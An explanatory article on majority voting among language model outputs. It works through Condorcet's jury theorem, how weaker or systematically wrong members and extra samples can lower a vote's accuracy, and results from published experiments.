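# Majority voting among language models and how weak or misleading members defeat it

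## What is majority voting over language model outputs, and why might it work?

Majority voting is a method of combining several language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each model answers the same question, and the system returns the most common answer. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to train anything or decide in advance which model to trust. The hope is that models that are wrong will give different answers while models that are right will agree, so that the group is right more often than any one model. This sometimes happens, but the vote can also do worse than the best model in the group would alone, and the vote count may not show it.

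Each model that casts a vote is a *member*, and the members together form an *ensemble*. One model can supply several members if it runs with several prompts. Although researchers call the rule majority voting, it requires only a plurality, so an answer with two votes out of five wins if the other three votes all differ.

The most direct use of majority voting is answering questions. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) put 3,076 medical questions to twelve current models and combined their answers by vote. Voting can also label data when human labels would cost too much. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the reference answer to a training problem is one that at least five of eight model predictions agree on. Some developers also use panels of models to vote on the quality of another model's output. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that one such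 panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

### The procedure

A program first sends the question to every member, usually in the same words. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave all their models the same prompt so that any differences in the answers would come from the models.

Models often write out some reasoning before answering, so the program has to find the final answer in the text. It may look for a fixed phrase such as "The answer is", or for a typeset box around the result. The choice of extraction rule can change the measured accuracy. Gui, Chen and Shen (2026), in *Which Answers Agree?*, scored the same stored outputs of a small mathematics model under two rules. With a parser that could read mathematical notation, the vote was right 54.92% of the time. With a rule that accepted only the last boxed expression, 36.5% of the outputs had no usable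 answer and accuracy fell to 37.36%.

Next, the program groups equivalent answers. Members that write 0.75, 3/4 and 75% agree, but a program comparing the text character by character would count three different answers. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses another language model to group the answers, giving it a list of equivalence rules. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) compares answers in stages. It strips out formatting, compares numbers within a tolerance, compares lists and matrices element by element, and falls back on algebra for equations. The problem rarely arises in multiple-choice tests, where each answer is a letter.

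When the votes are counted, outputs with no readable answer are normally left out. When Gui and colleagues instead treated all such outputs as one shared wrong answer, accuracy changed by as much as 49 points on a collection where 22.64% of the outputs were unusable.

Ties need a rule too. Gui and colleagues break them at random, while Nananukul and Kejriwal break them in favour of the highest-scoring member. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) offers the options of declaring no consensus or querying more members until the tie resolves. *LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026) describes a project that uses three models to split printed pages of mathematics reviews into separate documents. If at least two models give the same output, the project uses it; if all three differ, it uses the output of the model with the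 best validation score. The best model is therefore overruled only when the other two agree on a different output. Voting improves on the best model when those two are right and does worse when they share a mistake that the best model avoided.

### One model or several

A single model can supply all the votes, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and so can reach different answers on different attempts. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 attempts from one model and returned the most common final answer, a method they named *self-consistency*. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. They argued that this works because a problem has many correct lines of reasoning that all end at the same answer,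 whereas faulty ones are less likely to end at the same wrong answer.

Self-consistency can only draw on what one model can work out. A vote among different models can add knowledge that any one of them lacks, but the models may also differ in quality. When Wang and colleagues combined PaLM with two weaker models, the vote scored 33.3%, far below PaLM alone.

Both versions suit questions with short answers that a program can compare. Essays and advice have no final answer to extract, and no two essays match word for word. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tried to apply voting to open-ended responses by grouping up to 64 samples by meaning and returning the most central response in the largest group. Across three small models, voting added between 10 and 29 percentage points on mathematics problems, but at most 0.30 points on a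 ten-point quality scale for open-ended prompts. The grouping worked, but nearly all of a model's open-ended responses fell into a single group, so the vote had almost nothing to choose between. A somewhat larger model's responses were similarly uniform, though the experiment did not include any model near the size of today's leading ones.

Majority voting can also fail when a question has several correct answers. In *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that produces a valid answer 60% of the time, but spreads those answers evenly over four valid possibilities, so each gets 15% of the votes on average. If the remaining 40% all go to one invalid answer, that answer wins, and drawing more samples makes its win more certain. They found that an invalid answer was the single most frequent one in 226 of 576 sets of sampled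 answers to causal-reasoning questions, even though every set contained at least one valid answer.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual mathematical argument for voting is much older than language models. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785 with juries and assemblies in mind. His theorem makes three assumptions:

1. There are exactly two options, and one of them is correct.
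2. The votes are independent: whether one member is right has no bearing on the probability that another is.
3. Every member has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is greater than one half.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows, considering only odd sizes to avoid ties. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards the right answer. With more tosses, the right answer is more likely to come up more than half the time.

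Take three members who are each right with probability 0.7. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, where the factor of 3 counts the possible choices of the odd one out. The majority is right in either case, so its probability of being right is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. Five such members reach 0.837. For any odd number of members $M$, the formula is

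$$P_{\text{maj}} = \sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{M-k}.$$

Under this formula, voting improves on a single member's accuracy only if each member is right more than half the time. With three members, the majority's probability of being correct exceeds a single member's by $p(1-p)(2p-1)$, which is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below. If each member is right with probability 0.4, a three-member vote is correct with probability 0.352 and a five-member vote with probability 0.317. As the group grows, this probability falls towards zero.

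Independence is the hardest assumption for language models to satisfy. Preventing members from seeing one another's answers is not enough to make their votes independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, anything that influences several voters at once, such as a misleading piece of evidence, makes their errors coincide. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) therefore treats independence as a central concern for anyone who wants to base safety claims about AI on a vote.

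*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three automatic classifiers of speakers at city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors were independent, then by Condorcet's reasoning a majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 87.7% of the time, one point above the best classifier. All three classifiers ran on the same underlying model, which the paper acknowledges violates independence.

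The assumption about competence can also fail, because a voter who is right more than half the time overall can still be wrong more often than right on some kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trial with witnesses who lie convincingly, where adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely, however good those jurors are in general. A high average score on a test therefore does not guarantee that voting will help on a given question.

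### More than two options

Most questions put to language models have more than two possible answers, so the one-half threshold no longer applies. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved a version of the theorem for plurality votes. If voters are independent and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one, the correct option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning approaches 1 as the group grows.

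It can take many voters for the correct option to win reliably. Suppose each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the correct option, and 35% and 25% chances of choosing two wrong ones. In List and Goodin's calculations, the correct option wins outright with probability 0.410 when there are eleven voters, barely better than one voter alone, and 0.965 when there are 1,001. Far fewer voters are needed when the errors are spread more thinly. If each voter is right only 35% of the time, but the errors are divided among four wrong options with at most 20% each, the probability reaches 0.974 with just 101 voters.

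With many options, a vote's accuracy depends on how much the wrong answers agree, as well as on how often the members are right. Gui and colleagues imagine a pool of 20 responses, eight of which are correct, and a vote among nine drawn at random. The vote is right 97.8% of the time if the twelve wrong responses all give different answers, but 20.5% of the time if they all give the same one.

### Measuring a vote against its members

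Some terms are easiest to define on an example. The table shows three invented members, X, Y and Z, answering five multiple-choice questions.

| Question | Correct answer | X | Y | Z | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | B (right) |
| 2 | D | D | A | A | A (wrong) |
| 3 | A | A | C | C | C (wrong) |
| 4 | C | C | C | D | C (right) |
| 5 | B | C | B | B | B (right) |
| Total right | | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

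A member's *competence* is the probability that it answers a given question, or a given kind of question, correctly. Accuracy on a test estimates a member's average competence on similar questions, which for X is about 80%. X is also the *best member*, the one with the highest accuracy, so its accuracy is the baseline a vote has to beat. The vote gets question 5 right, which X missed, but gets questions 2 and 3 wrong, which X answered correctly, so its accuracy is only 60%.

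*Oracle accuracy* is the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly. In the table it is 100%. It is named after an imaginary oracle that always knows which member to believe, and it is the highest accuracy possible for any method that can only choose among the members' answers.

*Error correlation* is the degree to which members are wrong on the same questions. Y is wrong on 40% of the questions and Z on 60%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 24%. In fact both are wrong on 40%, which gives a correlation coefficient of 0.67 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the errors always coincide, although five questions are far too few for a real estimate. Y and Z also choose the same wrong answer on questions 2 and 3. If they had chosen different wrong answers, both questions would have ended in three-way ties, and a rule that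 breaks ties in favour of the best member would have returned the correct answer each time. The vote would then have scored 100%, even though each member's accuracy and the error correlation would have been unchanged.

On the medical questions from Nananukul and Kejriwal, the best single model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, scored 88.3%, and the vote of all twelve models scored 88.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. All twelve models missed the same 3.5% of the questions, so the oracle accuracy was 96.5%. On roughly one question in twelve, at least one model had the correct answer but the vote was wrong.

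## When does a weaker member make the vote worse?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that all members are equally competent. When they are not, a member that is right more than half the time can still make the vote less accurate by helping to outvote a better member.

### One strong member and two weaker ones

Suppose three members independently answer a question with two options. One is right with probability 0.9, and each of the other two with probability 0.6. The majority is right in three cases:

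- All three members are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324.
- The strong member and exactly one weaker member are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432.
- The strong member is wrong and both weaker members are right: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

These add up to 0.792, so the vote is right about 79% of the time, while the strong member alone is right 90% of the time.

The vote differs from the strong member's answer only when both weaker members disagree with it. They correct a mistake with probability 0.036, but they outvote a right answer with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, four times as often. The vote's accuracy is therefore 0.108 lower than the strong member's.

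The vote still beats the members' average accuracy of 0.7. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, proved that this holds generally for two options if votes are independent and every member is right at least half the time. They also proved that, under the same conditions, making members' accuracies more unequal while keeping their average fixed never lowers the majority's accuracy. For example, a group of three members with accuracy 0.7 reaches 0.784, slightly less than the unequal group's 0.792.

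This is due to the stronger members, not the weaker ones. As Arrhenius and Markström (2024) point out in *More, better or different?*, an unequal group can match the average competence of an equal one only by including some stronger members, and these raise its accuracy. In their example of a group with competences of 1, 1 and 0.1, the majority is always right because the two infallible members outvote the third. A weak member is harmless when its vote never changes the result. Average competence is therefore a poor guide to whether a vote will beat the best member.

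### The break-even rule

How good do the weaker members have to be? Let the strong member be right with probability $p$ and each weaker member with probability $q$. The vote beats the strong member if corrections are more likely than wrongful overrulings:

$$(1-p)\,q^2 > p\,(1-q)^2.$$

Dividing both sides by $(1-p)(1-q)^2$ and taking square roots gives

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds that a member is right. A member at 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. The square root of 9 is 3, so each weaker member needs odds better than 3 to 1, or a competence above 0.75. The table gives the threshold for other values of $p$, along with the accuracy of the vote when both weaker members are at 0.6.

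| Strong member | Each weaker member must exceed | Vote if both weaker members are at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.648 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.696 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.744 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.792 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.816 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.835 |

Adding two members with an accuracy of 0.6 helps a member that is equally accurate, but makes the vote worse than a much more accurate member alone. The more accurate the best member is, the more accurate the other two must be for the vote to beat it.

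If the two weaker members differ from each other, the vote beats the strong member only if the product of their odds exceeds the strong member's odds. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, in *Are Two Better than One?*, state the rule in logarithms, which add instead of multiplying. Two examples from Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show both outcomes. A member with an accuracy of 0.70 should decide alone if the others are at 0.55 and 0.60, since the vote would be right only 67.3% of the time. If the member at 0.55 improves to 0.65, the vote reaches 71.9% and becomes the better choice.

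Similarly, in larger groups, two new members can change the result only when the existing group is split by a single vote and both of them side with the minority. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show that adding members at 0.60 and 0.65 to an odd-sized group of members at 0.70 improves the vote, whatever the group's size. But adding two members at 0.60 to a group of three lowers its accuracy from 0.784 to 0.781. Even a group with more than one strong member can do worse than either of them alone. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, a group has two members at 0.9 and three at 0.6, and its majority is right 87.7% of the time.

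Adding enough weak members eventually makes the vote more accurate than a strong member alone, but it can take a great many. If a member at 0.9 votes with two members at 0.6, the vote is right with probability 0.792. With four weaker members it is 0.786, and with six it is back to 0.793. It takes 32 of them to pass 0.9. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes the same initial decline in human electorates that add much less competent voters. The later recovery also depends on the members erring independently. If the weaker members always gave the same answer, they would win every vote, and accuracy would stay at 0.6 however many there were.

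### More options, and members that are not independent

With more than two options, weaker members do less damage, because they can outvote a correct strong member only if they choose the same wrong answer. Suppose the earlier members at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 face a question with five options, and each member's errors are spread evenly over the four wrong ones. When both weaker members are wrong, they agree only a quarter of the time. If the system breaks ties in favour of the strong member, the chance that the weaker members overrule it when it is right falls from 0.144 to 0.036. This equals the chance that they correct it when it is wrong, so the vote is right 90% of the time, the same as the strong member. If the system breaks ties at random, accuracy drops to 84%, because the strong member loses two-thirds of the three-way ties in which it is right.

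*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (Ali, 2026) also counts corrections and overrulings, but without assuming independence. Given a stronger and a weaker model, it counts "rescue" questions, which only the weaker model gets right, and "damage" questions, which only the stronger one gets right. The share of damage questions always exceeds the share of rescue questions by exactly the gap in accuracy between the models. For example, if the models score 70% and 60% and the weaker one could rescue 8% of the questions, it could damage 18%.

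The result then depends on how many of these opportunities the vote takes up. Ali had ten models answer 3,000 graduate-level science questions 24 times each, then pooled the answers of every possible pair and took the most common answer. When both models' answers counted equally, the pool got 47% of the rescue questions right and 28% of the damage questions wrong. But there were more damage questions than rescue questions, so the average pair scored 0.77 percentage points lower than its stronger model alone. At those average rates, adding the weaker model helps only if the accuracy gap between the two models is smaller than about two-thirds of the share of questions the weaker one could rescue.

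### An experiment with four specialists

The clearest demonstration with language models is now several years old. Si, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts*, built four specialists out of Codex, an early OpenAI model far weaker than today's. The specialists differed only in their prompts:

- The factual specialist received ten Wikipedia passages with each question.
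- The multihop specialist, meant for questions that combine several facts, saw worked examples of step-by-step reasoning.
- The mathematics specialist saw worked solutions to problems from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics set.
- The commonsense specialist first had Codex write ten relevant pieces of knowledge, then used them to answer.

All four specialists answered 400 questions sampled from each of 12 datasets. The researchers compared a majority vote with each specialist alone and with a trained selector, which picks one of the four answers. The table shows accuracy in percent on one dataset of each type, and the average over all 12.

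| Dataset | Factual | Multihop | Mathematics | Commonsense | Vote | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual) | 42.8 | 34.8 | 21.0 | 32.5 | 33.8 | 39.0 |
| BeerQA (multihop) | 27.0 | 46.3 | 34.0 | 38.5 | 33.0 | 46.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 41.5 | 26.5 | 63.5 |
| CommonsenseQA (commonsense) | 46.6 | 55.2 | 51.1 | 78.4 | 57.0 | 78.9 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 38.4 | 47.2 | 46.2 | 49.6 | 43.6 | 57.6 |

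The vote did worse than the best specialist on each of the 12 datasets. It averaged 43.6%, which was 6 points below the best single specialist overall and also below the 45.3% that came from picking a specialist at random for each question. Feld and Grofman's theorem, under which the vote does at least as well as the average member, did not apply because most of the datasets allow many different answers, the specialists were often right less than half the time, and all four ran on the same model. One dataset, CommonsenseQA 2.0, consists of yes-or-no questions, and every specialist scored above 50% on it. The vote scored 63.0%, above the specialists' average of 62.0% but below the best one's 65.3%, as the arithmetic for independent members would suggest.

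The individual scores are now only of historical interest, but a vote among newer models can also score lower than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), fifteen models voting together scored 84.3%, while the best of them alone scored 90.5%.

### Why the vote scored 26.5% on GSM8K

The mathematics specialist solved 61.8% of the GSM8K problems, but the four-model vote solved only 26.5%. The obvious explanation is that the other three voters were too weak, since each was right less than half the time. When there are only two options, members that weak can often outvote even a perfect member. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives an example in which an infallible member votes with two members who are each right 28% of the time, and the majority is right 48% of the time.

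GSM8K problems have numerical answers, though, so unskilled voters can be wrong in many different ways and need not agree. Suppose the four specialists had made independent errors and never shared a wrong answer. On about 50% of the problems, at least two of them would have been right, which is enough to win the vote. On many of the others, one correct answer would have tied with three different wrong ones, and breaking those ties at random would have raised the vote's score to about 59%. Lack of skill is therefore enough to explain why the vote did not beat the mathematics specialist, but it does not by itself explain a score as low as 26.5%.

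Some of the remaining loss must have come from how the votes were counted. The scores imply that the four specialists gave 610 correct answers in total, spread over 303 of the 400 problems. Only 47 of those answers came from the factual specialist, so at most 47 problems had four correct answers. Even if the overlaps fell on as few problems as these figures allow, 130 problems had two or more correct answers. The vote was right on only 106 problems, so on at least 24 problems it was wrong even though two or more specialists were right.

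This can happen in two ways. Two specialists may have shared a wrong answer, producing a 2–2 tie that the wrong answer won. Or the program may have counted two equivalent correct answers as different, because Si and colleagues defined the winner as the most frequent answer *string*. In one of their examples, a question about where the body absorbs food, two specialists answered "small intestines" and the mathematics specialist gave the same answer as a full sentence, which can split the vote.

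Ties are probably the more important cause on GSM8K. The researchers also used exact matching to decide which answers were correct, so any two correct answers should have been nearly identical as text. Neither the paper nor the guide to Si and colleagues' released code gives a rule for breaking ties. With four voters, that rule could matter a great deal. For example, if ties went to whichever specialist came first in a list, they might all go to the factual specialist, which was right on only 11.8% of these problems.

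Results on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, also suggest that lack of skill was only part of the problem. Three of the specialists scored 75.4%, 75.9% and 92.2% there. If their errors were independent, at least two of the three would have been right about 91% of the time. The vote scored 68.8%, lower than any of them. The GSM8K result is good evidence that non-expert members can make a vote less accurate than an expert, but the 35-point drop overstates the harm from their lack of expertise.

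### Expertise varies by question

The trained selector did much better than the vote with the same four answers. It was a random forest, a method that combines the outputs of many small decision trees. For each answer, it estimated the probability of being correct, and the system returned the answer with the highest estimate. The estimate drew on several kinds of information:

- which specialist gave the answer
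- features of the question, such as its length, its question word and how many numbers it contained
- features of the answer, such as its length and the probability Codex assigned to it
- how many of the specialists gave the same answer, and how much their wording overlapped

The selector averaged 57.6%, 8 points above the best specialist. Si and colleagues had trained it on 100 questions from each of the 12 datasets, so it had seen labelled examples of the kinds of question in the test. When they instead showed Codex 14 examples and asked it to choose among the answers, accuracy was 51.4%. Choosing a correct answer whenever one was available would have given 69.9% (the oracle accuracy), so even the trained selector missed many correct answers.

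Always trusting the specialist with the best average would not have achieved this. That was the commonsense specialist, which was 20 points behind the mathematics specialist on GSM8K and 10 points behind the factual specialist on Natural Questions. The same problem occurs when the members are different models rather than different prompts. In the pool of models in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), the model with the best overall score got 57.5% on GSM8K, while another got 74.2%. Giving better members more weight, a standard remedy for unequal competence, has the same problem if the weights are the same for every question.

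A separate ranking for each type of question helps more. Sending every question to the specialist for its type would have scored 56.8%, if someone had labelled the types correctly in advance. But a question's type is only a rough guide to which specialist will do best. HotpotQA is a multihop dataset, yet the factual specialist did best on it, probably because the questions also require a lot of knowledge and the Wikipedia passages supplied it. Even on GSM8K, the mathematics specialist was wrong and at least one other specialist was right on 14% of the problems. *Symbolic Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Yun and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues for choosing models question by question, since questions within one task can call for different expertise.

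The question alone gives little indication of which member to trust. When Si and colleagues trained a selector that used only the question, it scored 50.2%, barely above the best specialist. Most of the full selector's advantage came from using the specialists' answers, including how far they agreed. Agreement was useful when the selector could combine it with which specialists agreed and the kind of question, both of which a plain vote count ignores.

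## Do more votes help, and on which questions do they hurt?

Under Condorcet's theorem, large groups have an advantage, and it is easy to create one by sampling a single model hundreds of times. The samples satisfy the theorem's independence assumption because each is a fresh random draw once the question is fixed. But the theorem applies to one question at a time. A model that scores 70% on a test may be nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others. Extra votes make the majority more likely to be right on the first kind of question and less likely on the second.

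### Easy and hard questions

As votes accumulate, each answer's share of them approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the model's most likely answer eventually wins. The chance that the vote is right therefore approaches certainty if that answer is correct and zero if it is wrong. Lingjiao Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, call a question *easy* in the first case and *hard* in the second. A question can be easy for one model and hard for another.

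Two examples come from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims to fact-check, each with four possible verdicts. On one claim, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, which makes the claim easy. On another, it gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a majority vote of a thousand samples is almost never right.

The speed of this process depends on the margin $\gamma$, the gap in probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if $K$ independent votes are spread over $A$ possible answers, the most likely answer wins with probability at least

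$$1-(A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

For the second claim, $\gamma$ is 0.22, so the majority verdict from 200 votes is wrong at least 97% of the time. Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee.

With two options, a question is easy if the model is right more than half the time. With more options, it also matters how much the wrong answers agree. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) shows that this can reverse the limit that the vote's accuracy approaches as votes are added. If a model is right 40% of the time on a three-option question, accuracy tends to 0 when all the errors fall on one wrong option, and to 1 when they are split evenly.

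Over a whole test, the vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of easy questions. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) measured this limit with a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times. The correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came on problems that the model usually got wrong, but with wrong answers too scattered to outvote the correct one.

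### What two more votes change

For two options, the effect of extra votes has an exact formula. Suppose an odd number $K$ of votes has been cast and two more arrive. As when two members join a group, they matter only if the existing votes were split by one. The result then changes in two cases:

- The correct answer was one vote behind, and both new votes are correct. This has probability $\binom{K}{(K+1)/2}\,p^{(K+3)/2}(1-p)^{(K+1)/2}$.
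- The correct answer was one vote ahead, and both new votes are wrong. This has probability $\binom{K}{(K+1)/2}\,p^{(K+1)/2}(1-p)^{(K+3)/2}$.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in accuracy:

$$P_{K+2}-P_K=\binom{K}{\frac{K+1}{2}}\,[p(1-p)]^{\frac{K+1}{2}}\,(2p-1).$$

As in the three-member case, whether more votes help or hurt depends only on whether $p$ is above or below one half. The factor $p(1-p)$ determines how long the effect lasts as votes are added. This factor is largest when $p$ is near one half, so the majority's accuracy on questions where the model is nearly undecided keeps changing long after its accuracy on other questions has settled.

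### A test with both kinds of question

Take a test on which 60% of the questions are easy, with $p=0.85$, and 40% are hard, with $p=0.4$.

| Votes | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.711 |
| 7 | 0.988 | 0.290 | 0.709 |
| 21 | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.670 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 0.600 |

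Accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly at first but has little room to improve after five votes. On the hard questions, a single sample's chance of being correct is closer to one half, so accuracy falls more slowly and for longer. By 21 votes, these losses have cancelled the gains, and larger votes are less accurate overall than a single sample.

The best number of votes is the point at which the gains on easy questions no longer exceed the losses on hard ones. If a share $\alpha$ of the questions is easy, with accuracy $p_1$, and the rest are hard, with accuracy $p_2$, setting the two equal gives the formula in Lingjiao Chen and colleagues:

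$$K^*=\frac{2\,\ln\!\left(\dfrac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\dfrac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)}.$$

The best odd number of votes is the one nearest to $K^*$. Here $K^*$ is 5.24, so the best number is five.

The formula applies only when accuracy rises and then falls, which is one of four patterns. The pattern depends on which kind of question has a single-vote accuracy closer to one half, and on whether going from one vote to three raises or lowers overall accuracy. The two extra votes raise it if $\alpha\,p_1(1-p_1)(2p_1-1) > (1-\alpha)\,p_2(1-p_2)(1-2p_2)$.

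| | Three votes beat one | One vote beats three |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions are closer to one half ($p_1+p_2>1$) | Rises, then falls | Falls throughout |
| Easy questions are closer to one half ($p_1+p_2<1$) | Rises throughout | Falls, then rises |

These conditions follow from the formula for two extra votes. The 2024 paper prints different conditions, which appear to contain an error. For $p_1=0.85$ and $p_2=0.4$, they would allow accuracy to rise and then fall only if fewer than 35% of the questions were easy, but accuracy in the paper's simulation peaks at five votes when 60% are easy.

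An early fall in accuracy, like an early rise, can reverse as votes are added. If half the questions have $p=0.6$ and half have $p=0.1$, accuracy falls from 0.350 with one vote to 0.338 with three, but reaches 0.356 with seven and tends to 0.500. Real tests contain questions of many difficulty levels, so accuracy can change direction more than once. Liu constructs a test on which it does so infinitely often, and proves that accuracy at any fixed set of vote counts does not determine the limit without more information about the questions.

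### Experiments with one model

Lingjiao Chen and colleagues looked for these patterns in GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions: high-school physics questions from the MMLU benchmark, TruthfulQA (which tests common misconceptions), the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and AVeriTeC. They collected 400 answers to each question and simulated votes of different sizes by drawing from them at random. On the physics questions and AVeriTeC, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of votes grew. Accuracy rose steadily on the easy questions and fell steadily on the hard ones.

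Average accuracy can hold steady or rise even when voting lowers accuracy on many questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 answers per question from two small, older models on 198 GPQA questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions.

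This is possible because a question can lose only the accuracy it started with. With enough votes, accuracy rises by nearly $1-p$ on an easy question and falls by nearly $p$ on a hard one, where $p$ is the accuracy of a single answer. A hard question that the model gets right only 10% of the time can therefore lose at most 10 points, while an easy question with scattered errors can gain much more. The largest loss on any question was 47 points for Qwen, but a few questions gained as much as 66.

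Newer models that write out long reasoning before answering mostly gain from more votes. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026), in *Best-of-∞*, collected at least 80 answers per problem from 11 open-weight reasoning models, most of them released in 2025. They used these answers to estimate the accuracy of an infinitely large vote, which was more accurate than a single answer for every model on every test they gave it. The gains on GPQA ranged from about 1 to 8 points.

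On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of one of these models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, rose from 74.4% with one answer to 90.0% as the number of votes grew without limit. Voting gained the equivalent of 4.9 problems on the 27 where the correct answer was the model's most common one. On one of those, the model was right only 20% of the time, but no wrong answer was as common. On the other three problems, a wrong answer was the most common. Voting lost the equivalent of only 0.2 problems there, because the model had been right just 0%, 3.5% and 16.5% of the time.

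Reasoning could make voting less useful by making a model's mistakes more consistent. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested this with two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the probability of a match rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

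But reasoning also left fewer questions on which this could matter. The share of questions with fewer than half the samples correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Across eight models on MATH-500, increasing the number of samples from one to eight added 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others. This removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, so the reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to begin with.

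The evidence from commercial models is weaker. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 samples. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite improved up to about 10 samples and declined slightly beyond 15. The decline is weak evidence that extra votes hurt, because another language model chose the final answer instead of a program counting votes, and Loo tested Flash-Lite on only 250 questions.

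### Pooling the votes of several models

When several models each contribute the same number of samples, the share of votes for each answer approaches the average of the probabilities that the models give it. The question is easy for the ensemble if the correct answer has the highest average. A question can therefore be hard for the ensemble even if it is easy for most of its members.

Suppose three members answer a question with three options. Members A and B are usually right, but a systematic error makes member C nearly always choose the same wrong option.

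| | Correct answer | First wrong option | Second wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.433 | 0.467 | 0.100 |

The question is easy for A and B, and a large vote between the two of them would almost certainly be right. Adding C makes the question hard. With one vote from each member and ties broken at random, the group is right 46% of the time, already worse than A alone. Accuracy falls to about 23% with 101 votes from each member and to about 1% with 1,001.

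C's low accuracy alone would not cause this. If C were right 10% of the time but split its errors evenly between the two wrong options, the averages would be 0.433, 0.317 and 0.250. The question would stay easy, and enough votes would make the group almost certainly right. A member that guesses at random does even less harm. It adds the same amount to every option, so it cannot change which one leads, but it narrows the margin and the group needs more votes.

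It takes three good members to offset C, which is systematically wrong. The correct answer leads the first wrong option by 0.35 for A and for B but trails it by 0.80 for C. These leads add up to −0.10, so the wrong option wins in the limit of many votes. Adding another member like A would raise the total to +0.25 and make the question easy again. Drawing more samples from the original three members, in equal numbers, would make the wrong result more certain.

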